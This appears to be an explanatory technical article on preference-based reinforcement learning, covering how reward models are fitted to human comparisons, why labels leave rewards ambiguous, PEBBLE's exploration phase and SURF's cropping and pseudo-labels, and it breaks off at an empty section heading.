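# Self-supervised representation learning in preference-based reinforcement learning

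## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why it takes so many

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, on a reward inferred from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated robot trying to walk, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such comparisons to score any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has watched, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate or write down as a formula. Its drawback is the number of comparisons it needs, which several groups have tried to reduce by adding training that requires none.

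The term preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a more familiar term that people now mostly associate with language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace PbRL to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, and treat RLHF as the broader category because it also includes corrections, numerical ratings and written advice.

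### The loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a state at each time step (the joint angles and speeds of a robot, for instance) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the return, the sum of rewards over time, as large as possible. Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer so that they can train on them again.

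PbRL takes the reward away from the environment and puts a learned one in its place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop on which later work builds. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise whatever reward the current reward model predicts.
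2. A program picks pairs of segments (short stretches of states and actions) from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a teacher as clips of one to two seconds. The teacher answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the program throws the last kind away.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the policy goes on training against the new version.

The teachers were mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The agents did less well on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level.

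People also have to keep comparing clips throughout training, because an improving policy reaches states that no early clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximised that part. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on forever.

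The cost of collecting comparisons looked tolerable in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. Needing so many comparisons is a bigger problem for robots that must adapt to their own users, because few owners will sit through thousands of clips. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) have this setting in mind in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*.

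### From an answer to a number

The reward model $\hat r$ gives a score to each state and action. To connect these scores to a teacher's choice, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It adds up the scores within each segment and turns the two sums into a probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

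Training then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Big( \mu(1) \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The preference label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the teacher chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the teacher chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose the scores in one segment sum to 2 and those in the other sum to 1. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the higher-scoring segment is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, about 0.73. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the teacher does prefer it, and about 1.31 if the teacher prefers the other. In the second case, the next update is much larger and pushes the two sums towards each other.

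The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so the labels can't determine the overall level of the reward. This is mostly harmless, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to an average of zero. Each label also covers a whole segment, which is a bigger problem. Their robotics clips lasted 15 to 60 time steps, and a label doesn't show which of those steps led to the teacher's choice.

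### Why a few hundred answers leave the reward open

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, so many different rewards can fit the same set of choices perfectly.

Suppose a hopping robot's reward model has just two features, the distance $x$ the robot travels to the right and the height $h$ of its body. The reward is $w_x x + w_h h$, and the two weights have to be learned from the labels. Suppose also that the robot is still clumsy, so it travels whenever it stays up and doesn't travel when it falls. In every pair, the segment with one more unit of distance also has one more unit of height.

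| Weights $(w_x, w_h)$ | What the reward favours | Predicted preference, ahead by 1 in both | Predicted preference, ahead by 1 in distance, behind by 1 in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | distance only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | height only | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (3, −2) | distance, and staying low | 0.73 | 0.99 |

All three rewards make the same predictions on every pair the teacher has seen, so they have the same loss, and a thousand more answers of the same kind wouldn't change that. Yet one would train an agent to hop forwards, another to jump on the spot, and the third to scuttle along near the ground. One answer about a robot that travels far while crouching would do more to distinguish them than all the other answers together.

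*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a robot arm. The user wants a box big enough for toys, and every comparison happens to show a large red box against a small blue one. A reward model can reach zero training error by relying on colour, and may later score a small red box above a large blue one. A learned reward can also predict held-out preferences well and still produce bad behaviour once an agent optimises it. This is called reward misidentification.

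The hopping example is not a trick of small numbers. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, fitting it to comparisons is just logistic regression on the differences in features between the two items. Only those combinations of weights that change some reward difference can be recovered from the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the error shrinks. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\Delta_i$ the difference in features within pair $i$. Then, under some regularity conditions and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

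$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((\hat\theta - \theta^*)\cdot \Delta_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. On the right, twice as many features call for roughly twice as many labels. The catch is on the left, where the error counts only so far as it alters a reward difference on the pairs in the data. For the hopping robot, mistaking (0, 1) for (1, 0) gives a left-hand side of exactly zero. The guarantee holds and the reward is wrong. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward stays a fixed distance below the best one, however many comparisons it gets, because the data represent some actions too thinly.

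(The theorem takes the features as known and fixed. A deep reward model has to find its features with the same few labels, so its position is probably worse.)

Even unlimited data leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises which rewards remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, including trajectory comparisons. How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Adding a constant to every segment's total changes no comparison, whereas rewarding distance instead of height changes which behaviour the reward favours.

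### Where unlabelled experience can help

An agent in training produces far more experience than people label. In the Atari runs, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. The other steps have no preference labels, but the data still include the agent's state, what it did and what happened next.

Self-supervised objectives are training tasks whose answers come from the data itself, so they can use such records without human labels. For example, a network can predict the next state from the current state and action, and its prediction can be checked against the next state stored in the buffer. To do this well, the network has to develop a useful representation, which is the set of internal features it computes from raw observations before producing an output. A reward model also has a representation. Its early layers compress the input (four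 stacked 84-by-84 images in the Atari experiments) into a short list of numbers, and its last layer combines these into a reward. Plain PbRL trains all of these layers on preference labels. Researchers can instead train the early layers on a self-supervised objective, either beforehand or alongside the preference loss. An objective used alongside the preference loss is called an auxiliary objective.

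The inequality above is a convenient map of where this could pay off, though it only strictly covers the linear case.

The number of comparisons needed depends partly on the behaviour shown to the teacher, which determines the $\Delta_i$. If the robot has already tried crawling, leaping and falling over before anyone judges it, then some pairs will differ in distance but not in height, or the reverse, and a single answer can show which one the teacher prefers. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent explore on its own before the first question for roughly this reason.

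Another is $n$, the number of pairs that the reward model trains on. Kaufmann and colleagues describe methods that crop one labelled pair into several shorter ones, and others that use the reward model to infer answers, called pseudo-labels, for pairs that no teacher has judged. These extra pairs don't add evidence the way new human answers do. For example, crops from a clip in which the robot travels and stays upright will mostly show the same behaviour.

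The remaining factor is the reward model's features, which affect $d$. If learning to predict the next state has already reduced the images to a few quantities, such as speed and height, the reward model has fewer weights to learn from the labels. But prediction can't reveal whether the teacher cares about speed or height. It could even discard something the teacher cares about because it hardly affects what happens next. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gain outweighs that risk.

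### How researchers test the savings

Most of those experiments use two collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite has locomotion tasks, with a two-legged walker, a four-legged "quadruped" and a running "cheetah". Meta-World has manipulation tasks, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers with a robot arm. Both are still used in 2026, sometimes in modified form. *PAWS* (2026), for example, uses a variant of Meta-World that randomises the goal and the arm's starting position and includes the target in the state, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those from the original tasks.

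The teacher in these tests is usually a program that answers using the task's true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), whose *B-Pref* benchmark made this arrangement standard, explain that real people are too slow for repeated experiments and that nobody can look up a person's true reward to check the result. They allowed 500 to 2,000 labels on locomotion and 10,000 to 20,000 on manipulation. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, one person would need between 17 and 28 hours to give 20,000 answers for a single run.

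A program that never errs is a poor substitute for a person, so Lee and colleagues defined six simulated teachers, one perfect and five that are each imperfect in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the larger sum of true rewards |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither segment reaches a minimum true reward |
| Myopic | Shrinks the weight of each step by a factor of 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip |
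| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward |

If the true rewards of two segments sum to 2 and 1, the oracle teacher always picks the better segment, the mistake teacher picks it 90% of the time and the noisy teacher 73% of the time. The myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step segment less than 1% of the weight it gives the last. The thresholds for the skip and equal teachers are one tenth of the average total reward that the current policy earns over a segment of the same length, so they change as the policy does. Definitions vary between papers, and in the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues the skip teacher instead discards a random tenth of the pairs. Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers hurt performance far more than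 missing ones. The two algorithms they tested did well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did badly with the mistake and noisy teachers.

The usual score is the normalised return, which is the average true return of the PbRL agent divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means that learning the reward from comparisons did not lower the return. Values above 1 occur, perhaps because a learned reward sometimes comes earlier, for behaviour that tends to lead to success. On Meta-World the benchmark reports the success rate instead. Feedback efficiency is the score an agent reaches with a given number of labels. Lee and colleagues compare agents at the end of training, while Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, which favours methods that learn fast.

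Simulated teachers are popular, but it is less clear how well they can stand in for people. On the 2017 robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as perfect simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets of recorded behaviour. The averages are close, but on one walking dataset the score was 108.1 with scripted teachers and 90.8 with human ones.

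Researchers hold five views on how to reduce the number of labels needed. The first is that the agent should explore before the first question, so that the teacher has something worth judging. The second is that augmentation and inferred labels should be used to get more training out of each answer. The third is that the reward model should learn to predict what happens next while it learns the preferences, and the fourth is that it should get its features beforehand, with the preferences fitted on top. The fifth is that people should shape the features themselves by answering queries about which two of three behaviours are most alike. Researchers across these views also disagree about how many labels the methods save and which ingredient saves them, whether the resulting rewards hold up better when conditions change, and whether the learned features are any closer to the concepts that people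 use.

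## Exploring before the first question is asked

A new agent acts more or less at random. A simulated four-legged robot at this stage twitches and topples, and a person can't convey much by choosing between two clips of that. Lee and colleagues argue in *PEBBLE* that asking for preferences this early wastes the first labels, and that the agent should gather varied behaviour on its own before anyone judges it. Earlier work avoided the problem by starting from demonstrations of the task, but Lee and colleagues note in *B-Pref* that suitable demonstrations are often too expensive to obtain.

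*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea more strictly than PEBBLE, with an algorithm that collects all of its exploratory behaviour before asking people any questions. PEBBLE explores once, then alternates between asking and training.

### The four steps of PEBBLE

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with no teacher and no reward from the environment. It gets an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and every step goes into the replay buffer.
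2. A program draws pairs of segments from the buffer, a teacher compares them, and the reward model trains on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, each with outputs between −1 and 1.
3. The new reward model scores every step in the buffer again, and these scores replace the old ones.
4. The policy trains on the rescored buffer while it collects new experience.

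Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. On the locomotion tasks, a round of questions comes every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, so the whole exploration phase is half as long as the gap between two rounds. With a budget of 1,400 labels, the walker and the cheetah get 140 questions a round for ten rounds, and the quadruped gets 70 a round for twenty.

### A reward for being somewhere new

The exploration reward comes from state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread over the possible states:

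$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}[\log p(s)]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the density of visits around the state $s$. The entropy is low when the agent stays in one spot and highest when it visits all regions equally often.

Nobody can write down $p(s)$ for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so Lee and colleagues estimate it from the distances between stored states. Draw a ball around a state $s_i$ that is just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $s_i^k$, among $N$ stored states. If the ball has volume $V_i$, the density near $s_i$ is roughly $k/(N V_i)$. When the state has $q$ dimensions, the volume grows with the $q$-th power of the radius, so

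$$-\log p(s_i) \approx \log \frac{N V_i}{k} = q \log \lVert s_i - s_i^k \rVert + \text{a term that is the same for every state}$$

(The full estimator also has a small correction for bias.) Without the constants, this leaves the reward that the agent receives at each step:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

This works because states in rarely visited regions tend to lie further from their neighbours, as the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates. Such a reward is called intrinsic because it comes from the agent's own experience and does not depend on the task.

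Suppose the hopping robot's state consists of two numbers, its speed and the height of its body, and $k$ is 3. The buffer holds four states in which the robot is almost still: (0, 1), (0.1, 1), (0, 1.1) and (0.1, 1.1). If the robot stretches a little and reaches (0.1, 1.2), its third nearest neighbour is 0.2 away, and the reward is $\log 0.2$, or about −1.61. If it leaps instead and reaches (2, 1.5), its third nearest neighbour is 2.04 away, and the reward is about 0.71. Once the buffer holds three other states within 0.3 of (2, 1.5), the same leap earns at most −1.20, so the robot has to reach different states to earn a high reward again.

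PEBBLE takes the neighbours from the entire buffer and divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.

### Why the old rewards have to go

The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains on stored experience as well as new experience. One network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. (This bonus is also an entropy, but of actions. A robot that jerks every joint at random has varied actions and goes nowhere, which is why exploration needs the separate reward for states.) The critic minimises

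$$\big(Q(s_t, a_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the stored reward, $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment determines $r_t$, so a stored reward stays correct, but in PbRL $r_t$ comes from a reward model that changes after every round of questions. Suppose the first reward model gives a lunge a score of 0.8. The teacher then turns out to dislike lunges, and the next model scores the same lunge at −0.5. If the buffer holds one copy of the lunge with each score, the critic minimises its error by predicting the average, 0.15, which neither model assigned. A large buffer contains scores from many versions of the reward model, most of them trained on fewer answers than the current one.

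Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by using on-policy algorithms, which train only on behaviour from the current policy. But the agent then discards its experience after each update and has to collect much more. Lee and colleagues keep the experience and replace its scores, which takes some computation but no new labels or environment steps.

Relabelling also lets the policy learn the task from the 10,000 exploratory steps. These steps enter the buffer with rewards for novelty, which don't measure progress on the task. After the first round of questions, relabelling replaces those rewards with task rewards.

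### What the experiments can separate

Lee and colleagues ran every configuration ten times with a simulated teacher that answered from the true reward. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE reached the same return on Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk as SAC trained directly on the true reward. Their baseline, Preference PPO, rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 labels, it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, but it used far more labels, including 25,000 for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole.

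The comparison with Preference PPO doesn't show how much exploration helps, because PEBBLE also differs in its learning algorithm and its rule for choosing questions. Two further experiments come closer to isolating the effect of exploration.

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. In one on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 labels, relabelling the buffer improved performance a great deal, and also adding exploration improved both the speed of learning and the final return. So both parts matter, at least on this task. Good questions may be unusually valuable on Quadruped-walk, since it was also the locomotion task where the choice of questions made a visible difference. On the walker and the cheetah, picking pairs at random did about as well as picking uncertain ones.

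In the other experiment, Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, and the agent did better on the quadruped and the walker. They report no such gain for the cheetah. The gains are good evidence for exploration in particular, because Preference PPO can't reuse exploratory steps to train its policy, so the gains can't come from a fuller replay buffer.

It still leaves two explanations. Exploration may lead to better questions, as the argument about wasted labels predicts. But an agent that has spent 10,000 steps looking for new states has also learned something about moving its legs, and would probably learn faster under any reward. The survey on intrinsic motivation offers some support for this second explanation. It describes an earlier method, APT, that used the same kind of nearest-neighbour reward before ordinary reinforcement learning. APT sped up learning considerably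 on the DeepMind Control Suite, with no teacher and so no questions to improve. To tell the two explanations apart, one could give the same 10,000 steps of exploration to the SAC agent that trains on the true reward, and check whether the gap between it and PEBBLE stays closed.

### The human trials

Lee and colleagues also trained agents on answers from people, each of whom watched one-second clips for an hour at most.

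| Robot | Behaviour | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Swinging the pole round | 50 |
| Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| Walker | Walking on both legs | 200 |

The benchmarks contain no reward for the first three behaviours, so here PbRL does something the standard tasks can't. The trainers could also vary what they taught, such as by having the quadruped wave a different leg. For the walker, the benchmark's hand-written reward was faulty. The walker trained on it got the maximum score by walking on one leg, whereas training on 200 human answers produced a more natural gait.

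The people who gave feedback in these trials had also written the paper. They knew how the algorithm worked and what feedback it needed, and could tell from experience which of two clumsy half-flips was closer to a backflip. A robot's owner would probably have to answer more questions. The trials also had no runs without exploration, so they show that the complete method works with people but not that exploration saved them any effort.

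### Exploration leaves the reward model untouched

Exploration in PEBBLE is often called unsupervised pre-training, which can mislead because it trains the policy and fills the buffer but does not train the reward model. The reward model's three networks, each with 256 units per hidden layer, still have random weights when the first labels arrive, and they learn their features from preference labels alone.

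In the inequality for linear rewards, exploration changes the feature differences $\Delta_i$ but not $d$, the number of features. If the hopping robot's state also includes 40 numbers that don't matter to the teacher, the reward model still has to learn from the labels to ignore them. Methods that shape the reward model's features address this separate problem, so they can be combined with exploration. REED, for example, trains the reward model to predict what happens next.

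### Not every kind of variety is worth showing

The nearest-neighbour reward depends on distance between raw states, so a unit of change in any number counts equally. Suppose the hopping robot also has a loose antenna whose angle is a third number in the state, and that angle is 0 in every stored state. If the robot stands still and flicks the antenna to an angle of 3, the new state's third nearest neighbour is about 3 away, and the robot earns $\log 3$, or 1.10, compared with 0.71 for the leap. An agent trained this way could fill its buffer with antenna positions, and a teacher would then have to compare clips of a robot standing still.

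*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) notes that diversity measures based on state distance can fail when there are many irrelevant features, because the learned strategies may differ only in those features and look almost alike. It suggests picking the relevant features by hand beforehand. This works if someone already knows which features matter, but in PbRL that knowledge is supposed to come from the labels.

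Choosing a useful distance measure is harder with images, because a moving shadow can change more pixels than a moving gripper. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) reports excellent results with Euclidean distance on control tasks but predicts that images will need a more carefully chosen measure. In *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021), a network with fixed random weights compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and the agent measures distances between these lists, which makes the entropy estimate practical for images. But a random network has no information about what people care about, so it can't identify the gripper as more important than the shadow.

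It is less clear how much this hurts PEBBLE in practice. In the locomotion tasks, the state mostly describes the robot's own body, so there are few irrelevant features for the agent to vary. The exploration phase also doesn't need to find good behaviour, only enough variety for the first questions. Useless variety uses up simulated steps, which take little compute, but it wastes labels when it ends up in the questions.

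Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that maximising state entropy often fails to produce behaviours that a person can tell apart, because the policy learns to cover many states and not to do several distinct things. They had people compare pairs of segments, and found that the answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in return between the segments shrank. Indistinct behaviour therefore produces wrong labels as well as uninformative ones.

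Their replacement is skill discovery. The policy receives an extra input $z$, which stands for a skill, and the exploration reward becomes

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

where $q(s \mid z)$ is a learned estimate of how often skill $z$ visits the state $s$. The second term is the familiar reward for rare states. The first adds a reward for states that are typical of the current skill, so one value of $z$ might come to mean crawling and another leaping, and a question can then set the two against each other. In an ablation on Quadruped-run, with a simulated teacher that answered at random when two returns were close, this pretraining clearly raised performance under both of the rules they tried for choosing questions.

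But for the runs without pretraining in that ablation, Mu and colleagues removed the exploration phase and started from a random policy. The ablation therefore supports exploring first, which PEBBLE also does, but doesn't show whether learning skills works better than maximizing entropy alone. Mu and colleagues' full method beats PEBBLE on most tasks with an unreliable teacher, but it also chooses questions differently and uses data augmentation.

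Other methods use human judgement to guide exploration. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) uses preference labels to steer the search for skills towards regions of the state space that people prefer, and *SENIOR* (2025) rewards states that are both unfamiliar and preferred. Both need labels before they can guide exploration. *SENSEI* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model's judgements of which images look interesting. This needs no human labels but assumes that the model's judgements resemble the user's.

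*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply the early behaviour directly. The model writes a plan for the task, turns it into code for the robot, and runs the code from different starting positions and with different settings. The resulting trajectories go into the buffer before the first question. They needn't be good, because they are there to give the teacher (here also a set of AI models) something recognisable to compare with the agent's own attempts. Without these trajectories, the teacher more often declined to choose, and the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up performing about as well. This fits the argument that early questions about aimless behaviour are wasted. It also suggests that wasting them may only delay learning, whereas in the Quadruped-walk ablation exploration raised the final return as well.

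### Whether exploration should be a separate phase

The exploration phase is still in common use five years later. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced RUNE, which keeps the phase at 9,000 steps, then adds a bonus for behaviour on which the reward models disagree. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) combines the phase with Preference PPO because the policy has no other guidance until a reward model exists.

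*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on the exploration phase. Its agent learns from several teachers with conflicting priorities, fits a separate reward model to each, and relabels the buffer with a list of rewards instead of a single number. All the questions, including the late ones, are about segments from the exploration phase. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR came closer than competing methods to an agent trained on the true rewards, on three control tasks and one manipulation task. This is surprising because collecting all comparisons at the start worked badly in 2017. Perhaps deliberate exploration covers enough of what the later policy will do in these environments, whereas random early behaviour in Pong did not.

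During the exploration phase, an agent that seeks unfamiliar states without any feedback will try actions that nobody would want a real robot arm to take. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that this conflicts with their aim of making the method suitable for real robots. They keep the phase because they work in simulation and because their agent collects only one trajectory per round, so without exploration the first question would have to compare moments from roughly a single trajectory.

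Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, think that the phase is useful but ends too early. As the policy learns to maximise the current reward model, its behaviour and the questions become more uniform. They therefore train three agents side by side after the initial exploration. One only maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus when a classifier can tell from a state which agent visited it, provided that their learned return is at least 90% of the first agent's. On Walker-walk, with a teacher that answers at random when two returns are within 10% of each other, this method reached a return of about 750, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE. With four questions in a simple navigation task, its average return was −211, compared with −324 for PEBBLE, but in a maze with eight questions PEBBLE did better, with 33 against 19. The navigation and maze averages come from five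 runs each, and returns varied a lot between runs. The walker result is stronger because it comes from ten runs and tests a teacher who can't judge close calls, which is where distinct behaviour should help most.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate exploration phase. Its agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict the results of possible action sequences. It chooses among them by adding the predicted reward to bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, what will happen, and the value of the final state. Early in training, uncertainty is high and the agent mostly explores. Later, the predicted reward mostly determines its choices. Across ten Meta-World tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE, which does have an exploration phase. The comparison did not include PEBBLE.

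Planning with a learned model accounts for little of that difference, since a version of the method with no uncertainty bonuses and ordinary question selection scored 62.6%. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward left the score almost unchanged, at 75.5%. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about what happens next lowered it to 69.8%. So even in a method that explores and asks at the same time, seeking out unfamiliar physical situations, which is close to what PEBBLE's exploration phase does, seems to matter more than seeking out situations where the teacher's wishes are unclear. Nabail and colleagues didn't test whether adding such a phase to their method would help further.

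## Getting more training from each label with augmentation and inferred labels

Exploration gives the teacher better pairs to judge, but each answer still trains the reward model on only one pair. On the second view, PbRL is short of labelled pairs, and a program can make more of them without asking the teacher. It can alter a labelled pair in a way that shouldn't change the answer (augmentation), or take an unlabelled pair from the replay buffer and infer the answer.

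Both techniques had already helped image classifiers learn from few labels. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, combined them for PbRL.

### How SURF trains the reward model

SURF keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase and its rescoring of the buffer, and changes only how the reward model trains. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones.
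2. For each unlabelled pair, it computes the Bradley-Terry probabilities from the current reward model and takes the likelier answer as the pseudo-label.
3. It ignores the pair unless that probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three.
4. It crops the clips, which start out 60 steps long. For each pair it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, then cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, with a separate random starting point for each.
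5. It updates the reward model on the cropped pairs.

Both crops in a pair have the same length because the Bradley-Terry formula sums scores over steps, so a longer crop could otherwise get a higher or lower total just from having more steps.

For one labelled and one unlabelled pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{labelled crops}, \mu) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[P > \tau] \cdot \ell(\text{unlabelled crops}, \hat\mu)$$

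where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\mu$ is the teacher's answer and $\hat\mu$ the pseudo-label. $P$ is the probability of the likelier answer, and the bracket equals 1 if $P$ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments that use states as input.

Suppose the teacher preferred clip A, in which the hopping robot moves steadily forwards, to clip B, in which it stumbles. The reward model gives A an average of 0.10 per step and B an average of 0.04. Over 60 steps the sums are 6.0 and 2.4, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 0.973. One crop might take steps 5 to 54 of A and steps 10 to 59 of B. If the reward is the same at every step of a clip, the sums are 5.0 and 2.0, the probability is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049. Another crop might take steps 1 to 46 of A and steps 15 to 60 of B, giving a loss of 0.061. One answer from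 the teacher yields 1,441 different cropped pairs, though most of them overlap heavily.

With a threshold of 0.99, the program accepts an unlabelled pair whose sums differ by 5.2, because the likelier answer has a probability of 0.995. Cropped to 50 steps, this pair adds 0.013 to the loss. If the sums differ by 3.0, the probability is only 0.953, and the pair adds nothing. In general, the sums must differ by more than $\log 99$, about 4.6, to pass the 0.99 threshold, and by more than 6.9 to pass the 0.999 threshold.

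An accepted pair has little effect on any single update, so any benefit or harm from pseudo-labels builds up gradually. A pair pushes its two sums apart with strength $1 - P$, so a pair with a probability of 0.995 pushes with a hundredth of the strength of a labelled pair at 0.5.

### What Park and colleagues found

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE at equal numbers of labels, using a simulated teacher that made no errors and five runs per task. SURF did better on all six Meta-World tasks, and on four it matched SAC trained on the true reward. On Window Open, it matched SAC with 400 labels, whereas PEBBLE had used 2,500 in the earlier experiments. This sixfold difference may overstate the reduction in labels, because PEBBLE might have succeeded with fewer than 2,500. SURF also beat PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000 labels.

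The ablations give better evidence of what causes the improvement. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels alone sped up learning and raised the final return. Cropping improved PEBBLE with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The same pattern held on Window Open and on Hammer, which used 10,000 labels. When Park and colleagues varied the number of labels on Walker-walk from 50 to 400, the gain from SURF was largest at 50 and 100.

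Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made PEBBLE perform worse. Combining either one with cropping worked no better than cropping alone.

SURF also helped when the input was images, and on Walker-walk with 200 labels it matched an agent trained on the true reward. Cropping shortens the clips but doesn't alter the images. Metcalf and colleagues use image alteration, a different technique, as a control when they test REED.

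### When a crop changes the answer

Cropping assumes that if one clip is better than another, most of its parts are better too. That assumption is reasonable for walking, because any 50 steps of a good walk look much like the rest, but it fails when the teacher's choice depends on one moment.

Suppose a robot arm carries a glass in two 60-step clips. In one, it moves smoothly but drops the glass at the last step. In the other, it shakes but keeps hold of the glass, and the teacher prefers this clip. A crop includes the last step only if it starts as late as its length allows. If all lengths and starting points are equally likely, that happens about 10% of the time. In the other 90%, the reward model trains on a smooth arm that hasn't dropped anything, labelled as worse than the shaky one. The full clips don't show which steps led to the teacher's choice, but these crops falsely suggest it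 was the ordinary ones.

Park and colleagues varied how much the crop lengths could differ and found that every setting improved on PEBBLE, although the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest. They ran this test on Walker-walk, where it is safe to assume that cropping doesn't change the preference, so it doesn't show what happens when a crop could remove a brief but decisive event, such as a glass being dropped.

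### Errors that confirm themselves

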